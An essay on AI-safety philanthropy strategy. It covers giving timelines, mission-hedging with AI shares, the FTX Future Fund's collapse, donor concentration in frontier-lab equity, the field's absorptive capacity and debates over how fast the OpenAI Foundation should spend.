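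The value of money after AGI is harder to settle. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who gives to global health, argued that superintelligence would either kill everyone or leave almost nobody in need of help, so donors should give while they can. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead take most people's jobs, leaving billions in need of assistance and making savings more important. Cook thought money would probably be useless, because the most likely outcome was that people would lose control or die out. Jackson Wagner expected a transition period in which donors would know better what to fund but would have to compete with many more people trying to shape events.

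Maresca's point is a good reason for a donor to global health or animal welfare to keep some money. It is a much weaker reason for AI safety donors, because money saved until after AGI could feed unemployed people but couldn't prevent a disaster that had already happened. Saving for that period therefore makes sense for an AI safety donor only if they are willing to spend the money on something other than AI safety.

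### Planning for a wide range of dates

A donor unsure which forecast to believe might look for a better one before deciding. Cook used the 2022 model to estimate how much this would help, using two forecasts with median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder almost certain of the later forecast would do about 40% better if it learned that the earlier one was right and changed its plan, and about 20% better in the opposite case. But shifting the probability from one forecast to the other by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference.

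Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding high confidence in the wrong forecast. A donor who already thinks both forecasts are reasonably likely gains little from another report that raises their confidence in one from 50% to 60%, and shouldn't delay grants to wait for it.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that everyone should plan for a wide range of arrival dates. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so it is unreasonable to be nearly certain of any narrow range. His own 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was famous for expecting AI soon, but even his 80% range in early 2026 ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

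A wide range of estimates for the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives also changes the best spending rate over time. Suppose a donor thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 50% or 3%. The overall chance is about 27% in the first year. If AI doesn't arrive, the donor should give more weight to the lower estimate, and the overall chance falls to 19% in the second year and 13% in the third. A fund should then spend quickly at first and slow down each year that AI doesn't arrive. By contrast, Dickens's 2021 model began with a low chance that was still rising, which is why waiting was the better choice in that model.

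Ord focuses mainly on work that takes years to have an effect, such as writing books, founding organisations and training researchers. He thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance that AI would transform the world within five years. A book that takes five years to have an effect would therefore keep 80% of its value, and would need to be only 1.25 times as good as a project with immediate effects to be equally worthwhile. He thinks AI safety groups may neglect such work because they already concentrate on early arrival dates for AI.

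Researchers must start training now to be experienced by 2035, so this argument does not favor saving money. But it depends on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. If there is a 50% chance that AI arrives within about a year, a five-year project loses more than half its value.

Some people accept Ord's wide range of arrival dates for advanced AI but would still concentrate on the early ones. One reader, who put a 50% chance on fully automated AI research within five years, replied that early scenarios are more dangerous, that fewer people are working on them, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. Work that prepares for early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes later.

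*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) quantifies part of this argument. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it may add about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth less when many others will also contribute, as they will if AI comes late. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come within twenty years as in the fifty years after that. But they also guessed that extra work aimed at early AI would be 1.5 times as relevant as work aimed at late AI, and that late AI would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.3, so by these guesses work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much.

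The result reverses if work today attracts more people to the same problem. In a second version, Cotton-Barratt assumed that any extra work would make the field permanently larger, and work on the late problem was then 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The guesses also varied so much that using one researcher's numbers instead of another's could change the answer. Still, "early" meant before 2035, which most of the late-2026 forecasts treat as likely or at least quite possible. Raising the first number from 0.22 to 1 would make early work more valuable in both versions.

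Donors, though, may have better opportunities if advanced AI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares fully automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It advises people who can start work immediately to focus on early dates, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI research is automated in 2027, the field will be short of skilled people and will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well. By 2035, donors could have built new organisations and might be able to hire AI researchers as well as human ones.

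Forethought also estimated that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, because a slower transition would give society more time to avoid other disasters, such as a few people seizing power. Its researchers admitted that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is. A donor who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should put 2027 first, unless a dollar reduces the risk much less in that scenario. That possibility is a much more serious worry for someone with $10 billion to spend before 2028 than for someone with $10 million.

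## Investing in AI companies to pay for AI safety

A donor who saves money for AI safety can invest it in the companies that build AI. If AI advances quickly, these companies may become very valuable just when safety work is most urgent. This is an example of mission-correlated investing, which means choosing assets that gain most in the situations where charitable money does the most good. The strategy is also called mission hedging when the assets gain because the problem the donor wants to solve is getting worse. For example, a climate donor could hedge by buying oil shares.

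Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly over the next few years. A diversified portfolio doubles in value either way. An AI-heavy portfolio triples if AI advances fast and gains nothing if it advances slowly, so it also doubles on average. The last two columns show the expected good from each dollar invested.

| Good per dollar if AI is fast | Good per dollar if AI is slow | Diversified portfolio | AI-heavy portfolio |
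|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

If a dollar does three times as much good when AI progress is fast, the AI-heavy portfolio does 25% more good than the diversified one, although it earns no more on average. In the last row, it does 17% less. That can happen even when each grant is three times as valuable, because fast progress leaves less time to make grants. If the donor could spend only a sixth of the money before it was too late, each dollar in the portfolio would do half a unit of good on average.

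The table ignores diminishing returns, which matter for a large fund. If *η* is 1, putting everything into AI beats diversifying only when, at the same level of spending, a dollar does at least 1.7 times as much good in the fast scenario. If a dollar does twice as much good, the best mix is two-thirds AI-heavy and one-third diversified.

### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

*When to diversify*, an essay from late 2022, expresses the benefit of mission correlation as an extra yearly return:

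correlation × volatility of the good a dollar does × volatility of the investment.

If the good a dollar does has a volatility (how widely it varies from year to year) of 14%, a basket of AI shares has a volatility of 25%, and the correlation between the two is 0.3, the extra return is about 1% a year. After ten years, the donor would do about 10% more good than the financial return alone suggests.

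The two volatilities come from *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022), in which Dickens doubted that the correlation is high enough to be useful. Across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only about 0.2. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI's scores on standard tests, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Dickens thought that even a carefully built hedge would probably not have a correlation above 0.5.

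Dickens also compared AI shares with a diversified portfolio that uses borrowed money to reach the same level of risk. If that portfolio is expected to earn 5 percentage points more a year, AI shares have to beat their own average by 5 points in the fast scenario to match it. Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move more money into a hedge. In an earlier and more general model, *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Dickens found that donors should diversify first and eventually put 5 to 20% of their portfolios into mission-correlated assets.

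However, few charities would borrow to invest as Dickens suggests. Dickens estimates that a diversified portfolio with that much risk would have lost about 70% in the 2008 crisis, and accepted that donors who can't borrow have a better case for mission hedging. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, at a time when investors had few ways to buy shares in a company whose main business was AI.

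### What AI investments have returned

Recent AI investments have produced both huge gains and huge losses. The figures below for the hedge fund Situational Awareness come from Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* (2026), those for the autumn market fall from Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026), and those for Anthropic from Mint's *Anthropic vs NVIDIA* (2026).

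| Investment | Period | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Launch in 2024 to June 2026 | +1,551% |
| Situational Awareness | January to June 2026 | +439% |
| Situational Awareness | July 2026 | −67% |
| Nvidia | October 6 to November 20, 2026 | −47.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | October 6 to November 20, 2026 | −17.9% |
| S&P 500 | October 6 to November 20, 2026 | −11.6% |
| Anthropic, from its $83 offer price | November 19 to December 4, 2026 | +52% |

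Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, founded the fund Situational Awareness to bet on rapid AI progress. Someone who invested at launch had about 16.5 times their money at the end of June 2026 and 5.4 times at the end of July. By then, someone who had joined at the start of the year was still up 78%, but someone who had joined at the end of June had lost two-thirds. According to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner's $20B AI fund blows up* (2026), the fund started with a few hundred million dollars and reached about $20 billion. Its returns can't explain all of that growth, so much of the money must have arrived later and earned far less than money invested at launch.

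The fund held roughly $4 of investments for every $1 of its investors' money. At that ratio, a 25% fall in its holdings would wipe out the investors' money. When AI shares fell in July, banks demanded cash and the fund had to sell all its public shares. Borrowing can ruin a donor who is right about AI in the long run, because lenders may force a sale before prices recover.

In the quarter Nvidia reported in November, its revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, and it had not used borrowed money to bet on shares. Its share price still fell by almost half in six weeks. Investors were worried about the cost of the AI boom, and Nvidia had problems of its own, including a board investigation of its chief executive. A donor who had bought Nvidia shares as a hedge against fast AI progress would have lost money while progress was very fast. Six weeks is too short to measure the correlation between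 AI progress and Nvidia's share price, but the fall shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

Holdings in frontier labs have done much better, at least for people who invested early. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. By mid-November 2025, the stake he shared with Cari Tuna was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India, four times the size of the whole round. Ordinary investors could not join that round. Those who bought Anthropic at its opening price of $111.50 had gained 13% by December 4, when it closed at $126.

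### Whether markets underprice AI

In May 2026, two months before the Situational Awareness fund crashed, a commenter called OscarD replied to Dickens's essay on how fast to empty a donor-advised fund. OscarD thought it was reasonable to expect returns of 50 to 100% a year from Situational Awareness and a similar fund, based on their records. Aside from those records, OscarD argued that the share of the world's wealth held by owners of AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers could grow about thirtyfold in a decade if these industries went from about 3% of the world's capital today to almost all of it after an intelligence explosion.

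Dickens replied that other investors can see a successful fund's record too, so its past success gives no reason to expect more. A donor who extrapolates should use the long-run return on all shares, about 5% a year after inflation. A donor who expects more has to explain what other investors have missed. Dickens cited Fama and French, who found that shares that did very well over three to five years tended to do worse afterwards. On this view, several years of 50 to 100% returns are weak evidence that the next few years will be worse than average.

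Dickens is right about the past returns. Situational Awareness was up about 1,000% by May, but someone who read OscarD's comment and managed to invest then would have lost roughly half their money by the end of July.

The argument about the future is stronger, but it doesn't support returns of 50 to 100%. If AI companies' share of the world's wealth grew thirtyfold in ten years, that would be 41% a year, before counting any growth in total wealth. Today's shareholders also won't receive all of it, because new companies will appear and existing ones will issue more shares. If half went to those new companies and shares, the share of wealth held by today's shareholders would grow fifteenfold, or 31% a year. That would still be an extraordinary return, and it depends on an intelligence explosion happening within the decade.

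Investors can underestimate AI progress and still pay too much for AI companies. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, which people who think markets underprice AI can cite as evidence. But investors who value Anthropic at $1.68 trillion already expect enormous growth. Mint reported that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, thirteen times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, and it has committed to spend about $901 billion on infrastructure. Anthropic could grow fast and still disappoint investors, for instance if competition forces it to cut prices.

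The dispute over pricing matters more than the benefit of mission hedging. In Dickens's 2022 model, even with assumptions unfavourable to hedging, AI shares only had to beat the stock market by 1 percentage point a year to be better than a mix of global shares and bonds. They had to beat it by 10 points to be better than Dickens's preferred strategy, which picks shares by features such as low price and recent gains. Dickens thought there was a 60% chance that AI safety donors should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. MacAskill's proposal to save for an intelligence explosion requires much more confidence in AI investments, since he forecasts returns of 10 to 100 times.

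### When donors own the same shares

AI safety donors as a group already have an enormous amount of money in AI companies, through the OpenAI Foundation and through Anthropic's founders and staff. When AI shares boom, these donors can fund the best opportunities, so an extra dollar does less good than it does after a crash, when they have less to give. A donor who also invests in AI companies will therefore have the most money when extra funding does the least good.

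*When to diversify* estimates that this is the largest effect of mission correlation for most donors, and it is a reason against owning popular assets. Its example is a group of donors who together hold 30% of their wealth in one very risky company. The essay advises each donor to hold assets that differ as much as is reasonable from what the others own. An ordinary index fund only partly solves the problem because AI companies already make up a large part of it.

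Suppose AI shares make up 70% of the wealth behind AI safety grants and then lose 80% of their value. Total wealth falls by 56%. If *η* is 1, donors cut their giving by the same share, and nothing else changes, the next dollar does 2.3 times as much good as before. A donor who had kept $10 million in other assets could then save several good organisations from closing.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who knew the field how likely it was that the frontier labs' valuations or revenue would fall by 80% within two years. One of them reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, and would personally have guessed higher. This estimate is very rough, but a 10% chance is high enough to plan for. Chen also suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's established donors, had a lot of their money in AI.

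Another person replied that the loss might not matter, because charitable money would be worth much less after a crash. That makes sense if AI shares crash because AI has stopped improving, since the danger would then be further off and donors would have more time to rebuild their savings. But Chen gave the example of the government shutting down Anthropic and favouring a competitor. Anthropic's donors would then lose their money while the danger from AI stayed the same or grew. Nvidia's fall in autumn 2026 also came without any slowdown in AI.

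Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If the employees are right, shares in other industries would offer little protection, and donors would need some cash or government bonds. They might reasonably hold enough to cover two years of the grants they most want to protect. This would lower their expected return, but it would let them keep paying researchers without selling shares when prices are low.

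### The FTX Future Fund

In November 2022, AI safety lost one of its largest donors within days. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with a staff of five. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and by September it had committed more than $160 million to AI safety and other work on the long-term future.

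Almost all of Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on FTX and related companies. When customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them, because Bankman-Fried had misused their deposits. The Future Fund's five staff members resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Aschenbrenner, one of the five, later said that "from one day to the next, it was all gone", according to Protos.

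Organisations that had been promised grants but not yet paid were left with gaps in their budgets. FTX's customers and other creditors also had a claim to grant money that had already been paid out. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received FTX money, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company. People who had left their jobs to start AI safety projects when money was plentiful now had to compete for a much smaller pool of grants.

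Bankman-Fried's donations could be reclaimed because of fraud, whereas an ordinary fall in AI shares would not give anyone grounds to reclaim past donations. Today's AI fortunes also belong to many people, and an 80% fall would leave them with a fifth of their money, while the pool of money behind Bankman-Fried's giving fell to nothing. But a fall in AI shares would hit many funders at once, so even a charity with five donors could see all of them affected if they owned the same shares.

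Charities can protect themselves by asking for grants in cash and keeping reserves. A charity that spends $1 million a year and loses half its income has to cut its work in half immediately if it has no reserves. With one year's spending in the bank, it can carry on unchanged for two years while it looks for new donors. Donors who expect a boom and then a crash should therefore pay several years of a grant upfront, instead of promising yearly payments from shares they still own.

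### Whether AI safety donors should own AI companies

Some people object that investing in AI companies helps them build dangerous AI faster. How much it helps depends largely on who gets the money. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock market pays another shareholder, not Nvidia. The purchase may still push up the share price slightly, which makes it easier for the company to raise money later. *When to diversify* uses an estimate that each dollar invested makes an average listed US company about 3 cents larger, with a smaller effect for the very largest companies.

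By that estimate, buying $1 million of AI shares makes the companies at most about $30,000 larger. If mission correlation is worth an extra 1% a year, the donor gains the equivalent of $10,000 of grants in the first year. The investment then does more harm than good only if a dollar of company value does more than a third as much harm as a dollar of grants does good. Anthropic is worth $1.68 trillion, so it would have to do more harm than $560 billion of safety grants would do good. Someone who thinks the labs are likely to cause a catastrophe might believe this, and should not own their shares.

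Buying newly issued shares gives the company cash. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion. A $10 million order would have supplied about 0.01% of that. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold far more shares than planned, at a price above its target. Other investors would almost certainly have bought any shares a donor turned down.

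Investing in a young lab is harder to defend. Defenders of the early investments in Anthropic can argue, as defenders of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can, that the lab would have found the money elsewhere. But other investors could not have offered the endorsement of a donor known for caring about safety. An investor may also find it awkward to criticise the company later.

Owning AI shares also gives donors a financial interest in what their grantees say. A law that forced the labs to pause would cut the value of the shares, so a donor who owns them might hesitate to fund a campaign for such a law. Even if the donor is honest and never asks them to, grantees may avoid the subject because they know their funding comes from AI shares.

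Tuna and Moskovitz, who own no stake in OpenAI, have dealt with part of this problem. Tuna told Forbes India that in early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any large gains would go to charity and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from Anthropic's success, but the money available for their grants will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value unless the shares are sold.

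Grantees could also publish how much of their income comes from people with large AI holdings. This would help readers judge their work but wouldn't make them less dependent on those donors. Groups that investigate the labs or campaign to restrict them have the greatest need for donors who have sold their AI holdings.

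## How the value of a grant changes as more donors arrive

Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so the more they spend in a year, the weaker the next project on their list. The good a dollar does therefore depends on how much everyone else spends that year.

*η* can measure diminishing returns for all donors together, as it did for a single large fund. If *η* is 1, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total spending that year. A small donor's gift then does good in proportion to its share of the field's spending that year.

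Suppose a donor has $1 million in AI shares and the AI safety field spends $500 million a year. Over the next few years both grow tenfold, so the donor gives $10 million in a year when the field spends $5 billion. The gift is 0.2% of the total, the same share as $1 million would have been at the start, so the donor has gained nothing by waiting. If the field's spending grows twentyfold instead, to $10 billion, the gift is only 0.1% of the total and does half as much good as the original $1 million would have done.

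If the field's spending grows at a yearly rate *f*, waiting *t* years multiplies the good done by

[(1 + *r*) / (1 + *f*)]ᵗ.

Waiting is better than giving now only when *r* is larger than *f*, which has been hard to achieve lately. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that spending more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so a donor who waited that year needed a return of about 230% to break even.

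The result depends heavily on *η*. When spending grows tenfold, a dollar keeps about a third of its value if *η* is 0.5, but only a hundredth if *η* is 2. The formula assumes that the supply of good projects stays the same. If the number of good projects grows fivefold while spending grows tenfold, a dollar keeps half its value when *η* is 1.

### Money that may not arrive

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives the example of a $100,000 gift that would raise funding by 9% this year but by only 1% next year. Its author regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and did not want to repeat the mistake.

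But the new money might not come. Suppose the field's spending is equally likely to grow tenfold or to stay where it is. A dollar given later is then worth either 10 cents or a full dollar given today, or 55 cents on average, so waiting breaks even at a return of about 82%. Calculating from the average growth in spending, which is 5.5-fold, would wrongly put the required return at 450%. The 82% figure assumes that the investment does equally well in both cases, which AI shares probably won't. If they grow tenfold when the field does and stay flat when it doesn't, waiting gains nothing in either case.

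In December 2025 Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so. The company went public less than a year later. The share sale doesn't settle whether its wealthy shareholders will donate, which Marcus Abramovitch doubted in a reply to *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). He argued that few people who promise to give away large fortunes follow through, and in June he offered even odds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would donate less than $1 billion within a year.

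Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) divides its forecast of future funding for its own field into three unknowns: what the assets will be worth, how much of them will go to philanthropy soon, and how much of that will go to the cause. If each is half what donors expect, an eighth of the expected money arrives. Coefficient Giving is speeding up its giving anyway, because it thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

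One argument for giving sooner is that returns diminish as a field spends more. Suppose a field will spend $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year. If *η* is 1, meaning that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, the last dollar this year does three times as much good as the last dollar next year. A funder with money in both years should bring $1 billion forward so that the field spends $2 billion in each. Funders who have cash now can spend more this year to make up for those whose shares are still locked up.

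### The advice to sell frontier lab shares

The 2025 essay that warned frontier lab shareholders against donor-advised funds also urged anyone who planned to donate part of their equity to reduce AI risk to sell and donate most of that part immediately. The essay was openly one-sided, on the grounds that its readers already knew the case for keeping their equity.

Its main prediction was that AI safety would have far more money within one or two years. At the time, donors who cared about AI safety had tens of billions of dollars and were spending a few percent a year. One reader objected that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could already have spent ten times as much, and that excessive caution and slow grantmaking were holding it back. The prediction has been accurate so far. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024, and Anthropic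 has gone public. The reader was partly right too, since Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main limit.

The essay singled out policy work as underfunded. It estimated that AI safety advocates spent about $10 million a year to influence US policy, compared with $100 million for technical research. An extra $1 million would have increased policy spending by 10% and technical research spending by 1%. Meanwhile, people in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million to resist regulation.

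It also expected political influence to become more expensive. Opponents of regulation often own AI shares too, so a tenfold rise in their price would give both sides ten times as much to spend and neither an advantage. Once many people vote based on candidates' views on AI, politicians will also pay more attention to voters and less to donors. Money given early would still help, because it would already have paid for relationships with the officials who need advice.

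Early grants can help organisations grow, too. The essay compared this to the US Civil Rights Act of 1957, a limited law that prepared the way for the much stronger ones of 1964 and 1965. But that example was chosen with hindsight, and many weak laws were never strengthened. If another funder would have supported the organisation six months later, the early grant only brought its funding forward by six months.

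When Anthropic staff had a chance to sell in April 2026, they kept so many shares that buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*. The company's valuation later reached $965 billion, so holding was very profitable. Whether holding also helped AI safety depends on whether the shares grew faster than the field's spending, and on how soon the staff give the money away.

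### Donors who can give before the large funders

The 2026 essay that said lobbying groups were short of money made a similar appeal to smaller donors. It argued that large new funders will at first choose from organisations that already exist, so somebody has to start those organisations now. Small donors can also decide in days, while good projects often wait three to six months for an answer from a large funder. Manifund likewise argues that seeding organisations now will give donors more organisations to fund in one to five years.

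A rough calculation shows why this could be worthwhile. Suppose a $200,000 grant starts a new group, and one such group in ten later receives $20 million from a large funder. If that group does 10% more good with the money than the funder's next choice would have, the gain is worth $2 million. That is $200,000 for each of the ten seed grants, which covers their full cost even if the groups achieved nothing before the large grant.

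The value of some gifts also depends on who gives them. The essay pointed out that METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without losing its independence. Direct donations to political campaigns are capped at $7,000 per donor, so a hundred small donors can do more for a candidate than one billionaire giving directly.

The essay predicted that the new money would arrive slowly, and described Anthropic's offering as further off than it turned out to be. Most existing shareholders should be free to sell by about May 2027, so donors who want to give before them may have only until then. The donations could still take much longer to arrive, since shareholders who can sell may not give.

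### What limits the field's growth

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well in a given period. In AI safety, the usual limits are shortages of experienced researchers, people who can run an organisation, and grantmakers who can tell good proposals from bad ones.

A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might direct $30 million, or even more than $100 million, in their first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Placing $4 billion a year would therefore take about 130 grantmakers at $30 million each, or about 40 at $100 million each. By one count, the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers.

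A commenter who has helped allocate money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling because they could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the appeal, replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving for money, its extra work may fall below the funder's standard, or its renewal may be waiting for someone to read it. He also expected the new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

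Both can be right, because the five organisations could absorb $50 million with little extra investigation. That is a good opportunity for a donor with $10 million, but it is about 1% of $4 billion.

Hiring takes time even when the money is ready. The institute for mathematicians that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. Abramovitch argued that groups can't prepare for money before they have it, because they need it to hire the people who would prepare. Another reader added that new lobbying and animal welfare groups usually can't spend millions well in their first couple of years.

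Raising salaries would absorb money immediately, but it gets little more work done unless it brings in new people. One person said they had stopped working on AI safety because much of the nonprofit work paid less than $120,000, and they had medical costs and wanted children. Another replied that a salary like that could support dozens of frugal researchers, and said they had seen someone produce highly regarded research after six months of training funded with £10,000.

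### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving responded to the shortage of organisations by launching a call for founders in September 2026. Its *Project Tailwind* describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving also uses scouts, direct outreach and pitch days to find people who might not otherwise apply. The amounts below come from its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

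| Stage | Size of grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand a group with a strong record |

Founders can ask for more funding as soon as their work goes well, even three months into a pre-seed grant. Individuals can apply before setting up a legal entity, and for-profit companies can apply if their work has a charitable purpose.

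An organisation that spends a $20 million seed grant over three years uses about $6.7 million a year. The field would need 150 such organisations to absorb an extra $1 billion a year. If each grant were $200 million over the same period, it would need only 15, but few teams can use that much well. Project Tailwind could therefore considerably increase the amount the field can absorb over several years, but it is unlikely to do so before many of the new donors can sell their shares.

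### Plans for spending billions

Some people think AI safety funders could spend billions much sooner by buying services from existing industries. One essay, originally a contest entry on how to run the OpenAI Foundation, proposes spending billions on films, advertising and political campaigns. A film like *Barbie* costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. A recent documentary about AI sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the US. The essay also proposes hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year. Paying a thousand of them would cost up to $1 billion a year, not including computing.

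These industries can spend the money, but the next advertisement might not change any votes, and the resulting laws might not make AI safer. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) also notes that US law bars the OpenAI Foundation from making political donations, and Anthropic's fund won't make them either. Money from the two largest institutional sources therefore isn't available for an election campaign, though it could pay for a documentary.

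### The dispute over the OpenAI Foundation's pace

The OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion over a year. In *$1 billion is not enough*, Davidmanheim (2026) demanded tens of billions a year. Davidmanheim considered three futures. If OpenAI keeps growing, the foundation's wealth will grow faster than it gives, so it can give much more. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, money will matter less afterwards. If OpenAI's value collapses, the foundation should have sold shares while they were expensive.

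The third future is a good reason to sell shares but a weak reason to make grants, because the foundation could keep the proceeds in government bonds until it found something worth funding.

Michael Townsend challenged the first, writing that many recipients would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Davidmanheim answered that if the foundation's $150 billion grew a hundredfold, to $15 trillion, giving away $20 billion a year in the meantime would reduce the final sum by only about 13%. The reduction would be closer to a quarter if the foundation gave the money at the start of each year. Either way, it would still have over $11 trillion, which would be much harder to spend well if it already finds $20 billion hard.

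Tobias Häberli thought $1 billion was ambitious for a new foundation. Coefficient Giving started making grants in 2014 and didn't direct more than $1 billion in a single year until 2025. Häberli suggested that the foundation publish targets for increasing its giving rapidly, perhaps to 5% of its assets by 2028. Davidmanheim replied that the foundation could give through GiveWell, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor people) and other established organisations while it hired its own staff.

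Coefficient Giving has since done something similar, describing its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell as a way to expand quickly with little administrative work of its own. So a new foundation could probably spend several billion dollars a year well on global health. AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, and Davidmanheim accepted in another discussion that giving is harder in less established fields like AI safety. Davidmanheim also thinks OpenAI itself should pay for alignment research, so the demand for tens of billions a year is mainly about other causes.

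The foundation has kept giving at about the pace it promised. Besides its $250 million jobs programme, it announced $100 million for life sciences in April. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that share another $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. Spending $20 billion in a year would take about 65,000 grants of that size.

### What fast money can damage

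One critic of Davidmanheim's proposal warned that giving away billions attracts fraud and fills a field with mediocre work, and worried particularly about AI safety. Davidmanheim answered that a foundation in a hurry should accept losing up to 10% to fraud and waste, because limiting losses to 0.1% would be far slower.

That trade makes sense for malaria nets. If a year's delay makes each dollar 20% less useful, losing 10% of the money is better than waiting. In AI safety, bad grants can also reduce the value of good ones. If a hundred weak groups publish reassuring tests of AI models, officials may struggle to find the few they should trust, and young researchers may copy whatever work is easiest to fund.

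Political money can provoke a backlash. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington can use large donations, and that most of them follow the same strategy. His example is a draft federal law from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have strengthened oversight of frontier AI while overriding many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears that other politicians will conclude they will be treated the same way if they propose anything new on AI safety. Heavy spending by the AI industry has already discouraged some candidates from talking about AI at all.

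Leicht liked the draft and admits that this affects his view. The groups may have been right to hold out for a better law. But if all the new money goes to groups with one strategy, donors lose everything when that strategy fails. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups before the rest of the money arrives. This is a reason to spend early on new organisations and to be careful about giving large sums to existing ones.

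### Less good per dollar, more good in total

When more donors fund a cause, each dollar does less good, but the cause usually gains overall. Alexander Berger estimates that the cost of saving a child's life may rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 as new money reaches global health. The $5,000 figure matches Coefficient Giving's current standard, under which it would expect $100 million to prevent about 20,000 deaths of children under five.

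Suppose donors spend $1 billion a year on these programmes, the next life costs $5,000 to save, and *η* is 1. The cost rises to $15,000 when spending reaches $3 billion. The extra $2 billion saves about 220,000 more children a year, at an average of about $9,100 each. A donor with $15,000 could save three children before the other donors arrive but only one afterwards, so that donor should give early, even though the new money greatly benefits children overall.

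Coefficient Giving accepted the same trade in July 2026, when it halved the amount of good it requires from each dollar of its global health grants, which allowed it to fund many more programmes. Its AI safety team can't set a standard in lives per dollar, so the team will find it harder to notice when extra grants stop being worth making. Donors who expect much more money to arrive have the most reason to hurry with grants that take years to produce results, such as those that start a research group or train its staff. They have less reason to hurry with grants to an established group that large funders already want to support.

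## The proposal to save most money for an intelligence explosion

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought make the case that donors should wait until an intelligence explosion to spend most of their money. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress happen in a few years or less. MacAskill and Davidson think AI could greatly increase the number of good projects for donors to fund, as they explain in Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

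The argument is still at an early stage. Forethought calls the episode an informal conversation about research in progress and has shown a draft to Manifund and a few others. In mid-November 2026, none of the dozen newest publications listed under Forethought's *Our research* was a paper on the proposal.

For a donor with $10 billion, MacAskill's draft figure of 5% by the end of 2029 means giving away $500 million. Manifund's 30 to 50% means $3 to $5 billion.

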